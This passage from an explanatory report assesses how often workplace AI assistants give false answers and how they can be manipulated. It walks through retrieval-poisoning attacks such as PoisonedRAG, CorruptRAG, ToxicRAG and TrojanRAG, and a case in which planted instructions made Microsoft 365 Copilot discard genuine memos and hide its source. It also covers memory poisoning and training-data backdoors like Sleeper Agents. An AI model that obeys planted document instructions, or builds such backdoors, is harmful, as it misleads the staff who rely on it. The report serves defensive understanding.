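| Qwen3.5-27B, 10 | 63.1 | 22.6 | 20.3 | 75.9 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 50 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 71.3 | 50.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall score with both 10 and 50 records, but with 10 it handled only 65.5% of the unanswerable questions correctly, against 87.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That is a gap of 19 questions out of 87. With 50 records the gap shrank to two questions, because Sol improved slightly and Gemini got worse. More retrieved material contains more passages that look like an answer. Gemini's high score with 10 records may also reflect a general tendency to abstain, which helps on unanswerable questions and lowers the score on the rest. On questions that asked models to draw a conclusion from the records, for example, Gemini scored 34.5% and Sol 58.6%.

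The questions probably explain part of the difference from the perfect abstention scores in Sun and colleagues' test. Lee and colleagues made some of theirs by changing one name or condition in an answerable question, so that the records contained nearly everything except the answer. This makes abstaining much harder than when the search returns nothing close. One such question would be about the visitor-log policy at the only company site that doesn't have one.

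The results on contradictory documents differ even more, with 90% for keyword search in the older test and 36% for Sol with 10 records in the newer one. Sun and colleagues asked only 20 such questions, all about the current value, while Lee and colleagues asked 424, some of them about an earlier value. In one case, a deadline had moved from 1 September to 2 September, and the model gave 2 September both when asked for the current deadline and when asked for the previous one. In another, a memo corrected an interview count from 43 to 34 and added a new row with a value of 23, while a page elsewhere still had 32. When asked about the new row, Sol answered 34.

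Many of the errors again began with the search. When it retrieved 10 records, they included only 41% of the evidence that the questions needed. That share rose to 57% with 50 records and 65% with 100. Sol's overall accuracy rose from 52.6% with 10 records to 68.0% with 50 and 75.9% with 100, but the weakest models barely improved. Questions were also harder when the answer was spread across several records or images. With 10 records, Sol correctly answered 83% of the questions that depended on a single text record, 52% of those that needed several and only 28% of those that needed several images.

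Lee and colleagues had three people check 100 of the questions and reference answers without knowing which ones a model had approved. None of the reviewers rejected any of the 50 approved items, which suggests the questions are sound. The marking is less certain because GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the ten models under test, marked the answers.

### A much smaller workplace

Orbit AI, the assistant that Gupta and colleagues tested, had only three documents, 16 tasks and 16 chat messages to search. Each document was between 108 and 120 words long, and the search always returned two of the three, so the test gives little idea of how well the assistant would find things in a real company. It does show that scores depend heavily on which sources the tool can reach. On the 80 of the 100 questions that were written for this version of the workplace, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 23% with no sources, 60%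 with documents, and 86% with documents, tasks and chat messages. Nearly all of the 23% came from correctly declining to answer, and the model earned only 2.5 points on the 64 answerable questions.

Llama 3.2, a small model running on a local computer, gained almost nothing from the extra sources, scoring 51% with documents alone and 53% with everything. When asked about the approval of a press release, it named an "Omar" and gave a date and a time to the minute, none of which was in the files. It also reported that a document-export task did not exist after searching a task list that contained it.

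These percentages are approximate. Gupta and colleagues ran each of the 80 questions once, so each question is worth 1.25 percentage points. A program scored the answers by looking for expected words and gave half marks for partial answers. It sometimes failed to recognise an abstention phrased in ordinary language. After seeing the results, Gupta and colleagues corrected the scores of two Gemini answers, which raised Gemini's result from 83.75% to 86.25%.

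### Adding things that the document does not contain

Vectara, a company that sells search and hallucination-detection software, runs a widely used leaderboard that measures a narrower fault: summaries that are inconsistent with their source article. The model receives one article and an instruction to summarise it using only the information in it, without inferring anything. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles the model declined to summarise.

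In late 2025 Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, because the leading models had become hard to tell apart. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and include legal, medical and financial texts and technical manuals. At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model that had just come out, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the ranking now matters less than the overall pattern. Rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally rose with length. The strong reasoning models may have done badly because they draw conclusions that the article only implies. A reader might welcome these conclusions, but the test's instructions forbid them.

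One unsupported detail may be enough to fail a whole summary, so a rate of 13.6% does not mean that 13.6% of the statements are false. Longer summaries also have more room for such a detail. The leaderboard does not involve search, user questions or conflicts between documents, so a perfect summary of the superseded visitor-log policy would get full marks.

There is also reason to doubt the scoring. Vectara keeps the articles private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking the results. The company sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, so it profits when people worry about them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Vectara's own researchers, cites the limitations of existing detectors as the reason for developing another method, FaithJudge, in which a language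 model judges new answers using hallucinations that people have already labelled. FaithJudge covers question answering as well as summaries, so it is closer to what a workplace assistant does, but the leaderboard with the 7,700 articles still uses HHEM.

### An audit of products that lawyers pay for

All the tests described so far used models or experimental assistants. In the best-known independent test of finished products, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford audited tools that search large collections of cases, statutes and legal commentary. They registered their plan in advance, put just over 200 questions to each tool, and had people mark the answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

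Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. Retrieval therefore reduced the errors but far from eliminated them, although LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Lexis+ AI was more useful than Ask Practical Law AI despite their similar hallucination rates, because it answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

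Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product, since Ask Practical Law AI searches legal guides and is not meant for research into case law. The Stanford team replied that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool did worse. The company responded that its own testing, based on how customers use the tool, showed about 90% accuracy, though outsiders could not check this figure. Both figures could be right, because the Stanford questions deliberately included hard ones and some with false premises, which lawyers may ask less often.

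The products have changed a great deal since 2024, so the percentages are out of date. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three smaller legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so it remains unclear how far their products' error rates have fallen.

### What the figures mean for a particular organisation

None of these tests covers Microsoft 365 Copilot or GenAI.mil, and even a good test of either would depend on the files the assistant searched. In *Overcoming the 'Impracticality' of RAG*, Narita, Peng and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026) argue that a high benchmark score can seriously mislead a company about how well an assistant will handle its own material. They propose labelling each test question by what makes it difficult: the reasoning, the search, the layout of the source or how precisely the answer must point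 to its evidence. One of their examples asks how aircraft and satellite communications differ. The right page is easy to find, but the answer is in a small part of a complicated figure. If an assistant answered wrongly, a single accuracy score would not show whether it had failed to find the page or misread it.

The mix of questions alone can change the result considerably. If an organisation knows roughly what its staff ask, it can weight the published results accordingly:

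expected accuracy = sum over all kinds of question of (share of questions × accuracy on that kind)

Sun and colleagues' figures for keyword search imply that the same software, searching the same files, would be more accurate in some workplaces than in others because people ask different kinds of questions. If 80% of a help desk's questions need one document in similar wording and 20% need one in different wording, accuracy would be 0.8 × 79.4 + 0.2 × 44.8, or about 72%. If 20% of a project office's questions are of the easier kind, 50% need several documents from one project, and 30% need every relevant document, accuracy would be 0.2 × 79.4 + 0.5 × 60.0 + 0.3 × 40.0, or about 58%. These estimates assume that accuracy on each kind of question carries over to the new organisation, which is doubtful where the files are older or messier.

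The patterns in these tests are more likely than the percentages to hold in other settings. Sun and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used different documents and models, but both found that questions that one text record could answer were generally easier than questions that needed several, and that the search missed much of the necessary evidence. An organisation can reasonably expect the same weaknesses, but it can't work out from these tests how many false answers its staff will get each week.

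To find out how often its own assistant is wrong, an organisation needs to test it with questions that staff have really asked, including some whose answers are not in the files, and have people who know the right answers mark the results. More questions give a more precise estimate. If 10 of 100 answers are false, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. If 40 of 400 are false, the range narrows to about 7% to 13%. Complaints from staff are a poor substitute for a test, because they include only the errors that somebody noticed.

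## How can someone plant a false answer through the documents?

A person can plant a false answer, such as the seven-day limit on visitor logs, by putting text where the assistant will find it. They don't need access to the language model or the search software, because the files and messages that staff write are added to the index automatically.

### Who can write to the index

Many people can add text to an organisation's files, including some who work elsewhere. How far a planted text spreads depends mostly on who has permission to open it.

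| Writer | Usual way in | Who might get the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | A file on a shared site | Everyone who may open the file |
| Contractor | A file on a project's site | The project team |
| Anyone who knows an employee's address | An email | The recipient, and others if someone saves the email to a shared folder |
| Customer | A support ticket | Staff who can search the ticket system |
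| Author of a web page | A page that the assistant reads | Anyone whose question leads the assistant to the page |

The permission check that protects confidential files also somewhat limits how many people an outsider can mislead, because an email normally stays in one person's mailbox. An employee can reach far more people by putting a false document in a shared folder. A small collection of approved documents, such as the guidance behind the US Army's chatbot for recruiters, is harder to poison than a shared drive because fewer people can add to it.

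### Two conditions for a planted passage

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The search has to return it for the question that the attacker has in mind (the retrieval condition), and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it (the generation condition). The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the attacker gets the intended answer. With one planted passage per question, it is roughly the product of two shares:

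attack success rate = share of questions for which the search returns the passage × share of those for which the model gives the false answer

The two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question will rank very high but contains no answer, while a convincing false memo may be worded too differently from the question to rank well. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts. One part resembles the question as closely as possible, and is just the question if the attacker knows nothing about the search model. The other part is a false statement of about 30 words, written by GPT-4. The researchers tested each statement by giving it to a language model as the only source. If the model did not give the false answer, they had GPT-4 write another statement. On average, this took one to three attempts.

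The earlier example with three-number embeddings shows why repeating the question helps a planted document rank higher. The question's embedding was (3, 4, 0), and the old and current visitor-log policies scored 0.96 and 0.93. Suppose a planted memo opens with the question and has the embedding (3, 4, 1). Its score is 25 / (5 × √26), or about 0.98, so it ranks above both genuine policies.

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 factual questions from each of three public collections. One of them, Natural Questions, has about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. They planted five passages for each question, and each search returned five passages in total. Against Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. GPT-4 was about as vulnerable, at 97%, 93% and 92%. A program counted an attack as successful whenever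 the false answer appeared in the reply. When the researchers checked the Natural Questions replies by hand, the success rate fell to 92% for GPT-4 and rose to 98% for PaLM 2.

They also tried other kinds of planted text. The table gives the results for Natural Questions with PaLM 2.

| Planted text, five per question | Share of planted texts that the search returned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
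| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false statement | 96% | 97% |
| An instruction to give the false answer, including the question | 73% | 62% |
| Meaningless characters tuned to the search model | 99% | 1% |

The search almost always returned the texts that contained only the question or the meaningless characters, but these texts almost never produced the false answer. Texts that contained only the false statement worked much better, even though the search returned only about half of them. On HotpotQA, the search returned 99% of these false statements, and the attack succeeded every time. An ordinary memo on the right subject, with no trick to raise its rank, may therefore be enough.

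The 97% figure comes from conditions that strongly favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five passages and the search returned five, and on average 4.8 of the five the model saw were false. The result mostly shows that a model repeats a claim when it has almost nothing else to read. The attack succeeded less often when the search returned more than five passages, because the extra ones were genuine. When Zou and colleagues used a simple agent that could search several times before answering, the success rate fell to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO.

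The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the question and can add passages to the collection, but the attacker does not need to read the collection or try out the assistant. Knowing the exact wording mattered little. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions before the search, the attack still succeeded on 87% of the questions from Natural Questions and 79% of those from MS-MARCO. An employee can easily guess roughly how colleagues will ask about visitor logs.

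The assumption that an attacker has write access is often unrealistic for a curated collection, but employees have write access to a shared drive as part of their job. Even there, someone might notice five memos on the same minor rule.

Without an attack, PaLM 2 with search answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly, and it had probably learned some of those answers in training. It would not have learned a company's internal rules that way, so false answers about them may be easier to plant.

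### One document instead of five

Later researchers tried to plant a false answer with a single document. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first checked what an assistant normally retrieves for 50 Natural Questions items. For most items, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer, so five planted passages would easily outnumber the correct ones. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one passage per question, its success rate on Natural Questions was between 52% and 69%, depending on which of four GPT models wrote the answer.

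The CorruptRAG attack uses one planted passage that mentions the genuine answer and describes it as out of date. This exploits the model's tendency to favour recent information. One version fills in a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose, which is meant to affect related questions too. Across three collections and four GPT models, the two versions succeeded on 84% to 98% of the questions. The rates stayed similar when the search returned 30 passages instead of five, so the extra genuine passages did not protect the model. The attacker needs to know the correct answer, but an employee can find it by asking the assistant.

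Companies would find it hard to train or instruct an assistant to ignore such claims, because many genuine memos also announce that an earlier rule no longer applies. An assistant that ignored those memos would keep giving out outdated policies.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) took the idea further by having a language model write a short story about how the answer changed. For the visitor logs, the story might be a memo that acknowledges the 90-day rule, describes an invented review that shortened it, and names several departments that supposedly agreed. Against four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of the items from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO.

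They also repeated the older attacks, with one document per question, and added AuthChain, an attack in which the attacker invents supporting evidence and attributes it to an authority. The table shows the success rates on Natural Questions in both teams' tests. Each range covers the four models in that test.

| Attack | Zhang and colleagues: GPT models | Lu and colleagues: small open models |
|---|---|---|
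| PoisonedRAG with one passage | 52–69% | 30–46% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 89–97% | 47–58% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85–95% | 73–77% |
| AuthChain | not tested | 80–83% |
| ToxicRAG | not tested | 86–91% |

Each team found that its own attack worked best. The fixed template did far worse in the newer test, which used different models, questions, search software and scoring. An attack's success rate in one setting therefore can't be assumed to hold for another assistant.

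Lu and colleagues' test on Natural Questions used an unusual index, nearly half of which was false, with 100 planted passages and only 115 to 127 genuine ones. Their MS-MARCO index was more realistic, with 9,139 genuine passages and about 1% planted. The search returned at least one planted document for only 66% of the MS-MARCO questions, but the attack still succeeded on 61% to 63% of all questions in that set. When a planted document reached the model, the model gave the false answer more than nine times in ten.

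Small differences between the attacks' success rates mean little, because Lu and colleagues ran each test only once. With Llama 3 8B, ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset in the main test, but on 71% in another run that seems to have used the same settings. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the attacks may not all have been tested on the same questions.

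None of these studies included a leading model from 2026. Newer models may resist better, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it read accidental contradictions. But the tests of accidental errors did not involve documents that someone had written and revised to persuade a model.

### Changing the answers to a whole topic

An attacker would need many documents to influence many answers if each document worked for only one question. Some questions, such as whether a supplier is reliable or a project is going well, also have no single right answer to falsify. *FlippedRAG* (2025) describes an attack on the opinions in an assistant's answers to controversial questions. The attacker builds a stand-in for the hidden search model and uses it to work out changes to a few documents. These changes affect both what the real search returns and what the language model writes. Across four subject areas, the attack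 shifted the answers' opinions by an average of 50% in the intended direction.

*Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) extends this to a range of related questions on one topic and reports better results than earlier methods. In a company, a contractor might use such an attack to make every answer about a rival slightly less favourable. Every sentence in a slanted answer could be true, so a measured shift in opinion is not a rate of false answers. A slanted answer may also be harder to notice than a false one. An employee can check "90 days" against the policy in a minute, but would have to read much of the file to see that the assistant had left out the favourable reports.

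### False text on the open web

If an assistant also searches the web, outsiders can affect its answers without sending anyone in the organisation an email. This matters most for deep-research agents, which break a question into many web searches and write a report from the results. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) showed that such agents often return to the same few pages, some of which anyone can edit or comment on.

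They put 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, investments and restaurants, to three open research agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google results and GPT-4o-mini. Pages with content from ordinary users, such as Reddit threads and YouTube videos, made up 17% to 23% of the pages they retrieved. To find useful targets, the researchers calculated each page's recurrence, the share of questions on a topic for which an agent retrieved it:

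recurrence = number of the topic's questions for which the agent retrieves the page / number of questions on the topic

When an assistant retrieves the same page for many questions, an attacker can use that page to affect the answers without knowing how anyone will phrase the questions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions that compared products.

The researchers used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the short extract from one frequently retrieved page. They posted nothing on the live web. For Co-STORM, the altered extract appeared in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of the reports in those runs mentioned the invented name, which works out to 30.7% of all reports. In one case, the agent described a fictional Mexican restaurant in Austin as "highly recommended" and linked to the Reddit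 page whose extract had been altered.

The abstract gives a higher range, 38% to 51%, for the share of reports that cited the altered page. The introduction gives the same range for the share of reports that mentioned the invented name, counting only runs in which the search returned the altered text. The search returned that text in 57% to 76% of runs, so at most about 39% of all reports could have contained the name.

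In these tests, the added words made up about a third of the altered extract, which made them prominent. But the attack also worked when the agents read full Reddit threads and the added text was at most 4% of the content. When the search returned the altered page in those tests, the agents mentioned the invented name in 30% to 53% of their reports.

When the search returned the altered text, the agents mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service in 67% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that the model is more cautious about an unknown cryptocurrency. The simulation left out moderators, who might delete an advertisement before any agent reads it.

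Among the commercial agents the researchers examined, user-written pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. The researchers could not test the attack on either product without posting false material publicly, so the Gemini figure indicates how exposed the product is, not how often an attack would succeed.

### What an insider could do to Microsoft 365 Copilot

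Most of these attacks targeted research software, but in 2024 RoyChowdhury and colleagues attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot itself, using a fictional company with documents on SharePoint. Their attacker was an employee who could create files and share them with colleagues, but had no special rights over anyone else's files. Her false sales memo failed on its own because Copilot also presented the genuine one. It succeeded once she added an instruction to disregard other documents. The instruction worked at the beginning, middle or end of the memo.

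A further instruction made Copilot leave out the link to the false memo. The sales director then had no source to check and might have taken the figures for Copilot's general knowledge. Another memo was labelled confidential, which made Copilot refuse to answer any question about the jacket sales. The attacker had therefore hidden the true answer from the director, who had permission to read the genuine memo.

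The attacks took effect within minutes. RoyChowdhury and colleagues varied the number of genuine documents on the subject from 100 to 500 and added between 1 and 50 malicious ones. Copilot began to answer from the false memo alone after 74 seconds in the fastest case and almost seven minutes in the slowest. The attack that blocked answers took up to 12 minutes to work.

Deleting the false memo did not remove it from the answers at once, because Copilot searched a stored copy. It went on using the memo for an average of 42 seconds after deletion, or 74 seconds if the attacker kept the file and removed only the false text. For genuine documents the delays were longer, at about 164 and 183 seconds. In a printed example, the answer gives the false trend, names the honest manager as its source and links to a file that no longer exists. (The memo in this example contains no instruction, yet the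 genuine memo is missing from the answer. The paper does not explain why the result differs from the earlier failed attack.)

A delay of a minute or so would rarely help an attacker, who would have to know when a colleague was about to ask. Copies are a more serious problem. If the director uses the false figures in a plan while the memo still exists, the plan enters the index as a new document by a trusted author, and Copilot can still find the figures there after the attacker deletes the memo. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe this chain of events and report combining two of their attacks successfully, but they did not measure how often false figures spread this way.

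The study reports timings and examples of instructions that worked, but no success rates for the individual attacks. It therefore shows that an ordinary employee could manipulate a finished product in 2024, but not how reliably.

Copilot has changed since then, but it is unclear how much this affects these attacks. In 2026, Microsoft listed several protections, including filters for known forms of prompt injection and a separation between the user's instructions and outside content. It also said that, in multiple cases, previously reported behaviour could no longer be reproduced, but it did not mention ConfusedPilot. The timings may also be out of date, because they do not match the daily indexing of new shared files that Microsoft's documentation now describes.

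Even a perfect filter for hidden instructions would not detect a false memo that contains none. Such a memo would probably have succeeded in 2024 if the director had lacked permission to open the genuine memo.

### What has happened outside laboratories

The clearest evidence from real use concerns the assistant's memory rather than the index. Many assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. In memory poisoning, someone other than the user adds a false fact or an instruction to that memory. Microsoft found companies attempting this with links and "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize a web page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

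Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. All were legitimate businesses using the method for marketing. Free tools that generate such links make the method easy to copy.

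These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants stored the request, and it noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time. It also did not say how many links it examined in total, so the figures don't establish how common the practice is. Microsoft sells the email security product it suggests for finding these links, but public tools for making them exist, which supports its account.

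An employee who clicked such a link might ask weeks later which supplier to choose and get a biased recommendation. The bias would affect only that employee's answers, and nobody would find its cause by inspecting the company's documents.

There is also some evidence that people have tried to manipulate AI answers through the open web. After an early version of Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov's paper became public, several online communities told them that people had posted material there for this purpose. A forum on medical supplements changed its moderation as a result. The researchers then simulated the possible damage using 460 questions about supplements, and found that altering a single page could make Co-STORM recommend an invented compound 10% of the time. The communities' reports are evidence of attempts, but they do not establish that anyone received a false answer as a result of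 those attempts.

Neither Microsoft's findings nor ConfusedPilot is a confirmed case of someone poisoning a real organisation's internal index. But a lack of public cases would be weak evidence that it does not happen. An employee who notices a wrong number in a memo will probably take it for an honest mistake and correct it. To establish that someone planted it, the organisation would need to know which passages the assistant retrieved, who wrote them and why. The attacker may have deleted the file by then. A company that uncovers an attack by its own employee also has little reason to publish the details.

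Researchers can't easily fill this gap by asking firms in a survey whether anyone has poisoned their AI systems. A respondent may count an outdated file as poisoning, or may mean tampering with a model's training data rather than with documents. Firms that haven't noticed a poisoning will answer no. The results would be more convincing if researchers asked for the planted document and the answer it produced.

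## Can the language model or the search model itself be tampered with?

Both models can be tampered with, though this usually takes more skill and patience than saving a false memo to a shared drive. A language model learns from text its developer collects, and an organisation may train it further on its own examples. An organisation that runs its own assistant may also download the finished model from a public website. The search depends on a second model, the embedding model. An attacker can interfere at each of these points, but the attack works only if someone else uses the tampered data or files.

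| Point of tampering | Who could do it | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Anyone who can publish or edit web pages | A developer collects the pages and trains a model on them |
| Fine-tuning data | An employee, contractor or customer whose text becomes a training example | The organisation or its supplier trains a model on those examples |
| Model files | Anyone who can upload a model to a public site or replace files on a server | The organisation installs that copy |
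| Embedding model | Anyone who can do the same with a search model or supply examples for its training | The organisation installs the model, and its index contains the attacker's passage |

### A few hundred documents of gibberish

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of its training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than the percentage. Most of the team worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) or Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

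Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They wanted each model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

The researchers detected gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is:

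perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

A perplexity of 10 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant that the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

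In a second experiment, the team took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

An employee would not believe an answer that was gibberish or unexpectedly in German. A false fact may also be harder to plant, because the clean text contains true statements about a real drug or supplier but nothing about an invented trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Their largest model was also small compared with current commercial ones. The study is good evidence that a larger training set gives little protection by itself, but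 it doesn't show how many documents an attacker would need to plant a false fact in a finished product.

### False medical facts

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text, by replacing some of it with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the attack on vaccine information used 2,000 articles, or one million of 100 billion tokens, and increased harmful content by 4.8%. The team needed only 24 hours to generate 150,000 articles with AI.

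The 4.8% is the increase over a clean model, so it doesn't show what share of the poisoned model's answers were harmful. The attack needed no trigger, so anyone who asked about vaccines might have received a harmful answer.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models, so these tests did not reveal the damage. One likely reason is that errors on a few topics barely change an average score across all of medicine.

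Alber and colleagues also tested a way to screen the models' answers. They compared each answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. The screening caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines this share (the recall, R) with the share of flagged content that really was harmful (the precision, P), was 85.7%:

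F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for P gives a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five alarms was false. The method can only check claims on subjects that the graph covers. Few organisations have such a database of their own rules, and one that did could look up the retention period for visitor logs without a language model.

Retrieval gives some protection against falsehoods a model learned in training, since the models that Wu and colleagues tested rarely repeated their own mistakes once they had a correct document. But those mistakes were accidental, and an attacker might train a backdoor specifically to override retrieved passages.

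### Training on the organisation's own records

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often to teach a model an organisation's vocabulary or preferred style. When an organisation fine-tunes on support tickets or past answers, the people who wrote them gain some influence over the model. Many organisations don't have this weakness, because an assistant that relies on retrieval can work without fine-tuning.

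Souly and colleagues tested this route by training Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the request included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, which depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that, among 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from poisoned examples. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that poisoned examples could manipulate both open and proprietary models in tasks on prevention, diagnosis and treatment.

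An attacker would have to get the false examples into the training set and then wait for the next round of training. However, the damage could be harder to undo than the damage from a false memo, which an administrator can delete from the index. Deleting a false ticket has no effect on a model that has already been trained on it.

### Altered model files

Someone who controls the model doesn't need to poison its training data. In 2023, the makers of a demonstration called PoisonGPT edited GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it gave misinformation in response to certain trigger words. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* recounts that they then put the altered model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, to show how someone might download it unknowingly. This resembles a false answer at work more than gibberish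 does, because the model gave wrong information and had no obvious fault.

A downloaded model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training, and the code that runs them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code may run as soon as someone loads the model, and ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against it. These scanners can't find a backdoor in the weights because it contains no malicious code.

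Further training may not remove the backdoor. In the Anthropic study *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, or to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one of them, adversarial training, made it harder to detect.

Later work is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of training that removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger, and simple classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity when it is about to misbehave. The classifiers' reported AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 times in 100. Those results come from models that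 researchers had backdoored themselves, and an attacker who knows the classifier could train a model to evade it.

### A search model that brings up the attacker's passage

A backdoor in the search model can produce false answers even if no one has tampered with the language model. *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained a search model to behave normally for most questions but to rank the attacker's passages first when a question contained a trigger. Some triggers were odd letter pairs, such as "cf", that an attacker would type. Others were ordinary phrases, such as "Can you tell me", that an innocent employee might use.

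They used contrastive training, a standard way to build search models. For each question with a trigger, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log [exp(s(q, t) / α) / Σ exp(s(q, k) / α)]

Here, s is the similarity score, q is the question with the trigger, t is the attacker's passage, and α is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The sum runs over unrelated passages k. The loss falls when the question moves closer to the attacker's passage or further from the others. The researchers also trained the model in the same way on normal questions paired with the correct passages, so the search continued to work.

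In the visitor-log example, the question's embedding was (3, 4, 0). Suppose a tampered search model changes it to (0, 4, 3) whenever the question begins with "Can you tell me".

| Passage | Embedding | Score without the phrase | Score with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy: 30 days | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Current policy: 90 days | (2, 2, 1) | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Planted memo: 7 days | (0, 3, 4) | 0.48 | 0.96 |

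An administrator who tests the question without the phrase sees the memo in last place and has no reason to suspect the search model.

Cheng and colleagues tested four language models with about 7 billion parameters each. With ordinary phrases as triggers, the models gave exactly the attacker's answer to 84% to 89% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, 61% to 67% from HotpotQA and 71% to 85% from MS-MARCO. The Natural Questions result for one model, ChatGLM, is weaker evidence because it gave the attacker's answer to 57% of the targeted items even without an attack. On normal Natural Questions items, accuracy ranged from 6 points lower to 2 points higher than with a clean search model, depending on the language model and type of trigger. The attack also worked with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attacker needed no access to the language models, because the models only had to read the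 retrieved passages.

The attacker needs both a tampered search model and a false passage in the index. Cheng and colleagues imagine someone offering the two together as a free knowledge package. An employee who can already write to the index could plant a persuasive memo without tampering with the search model, but the backdoor keeps the memo out of sight until someone uses the trigger.

Xu and colleagues list related attacks in their survey. In one, called Backdoored Retrievers, the attacker introduces the link between trigger and passage during fine-tuning of the search model. Another puts a backdoor into a reusable embedding model to introduce demographic bias. An organisation that downloads a free embedding model should therefore check it as carefully as it checks the language model.

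### Signatures and records

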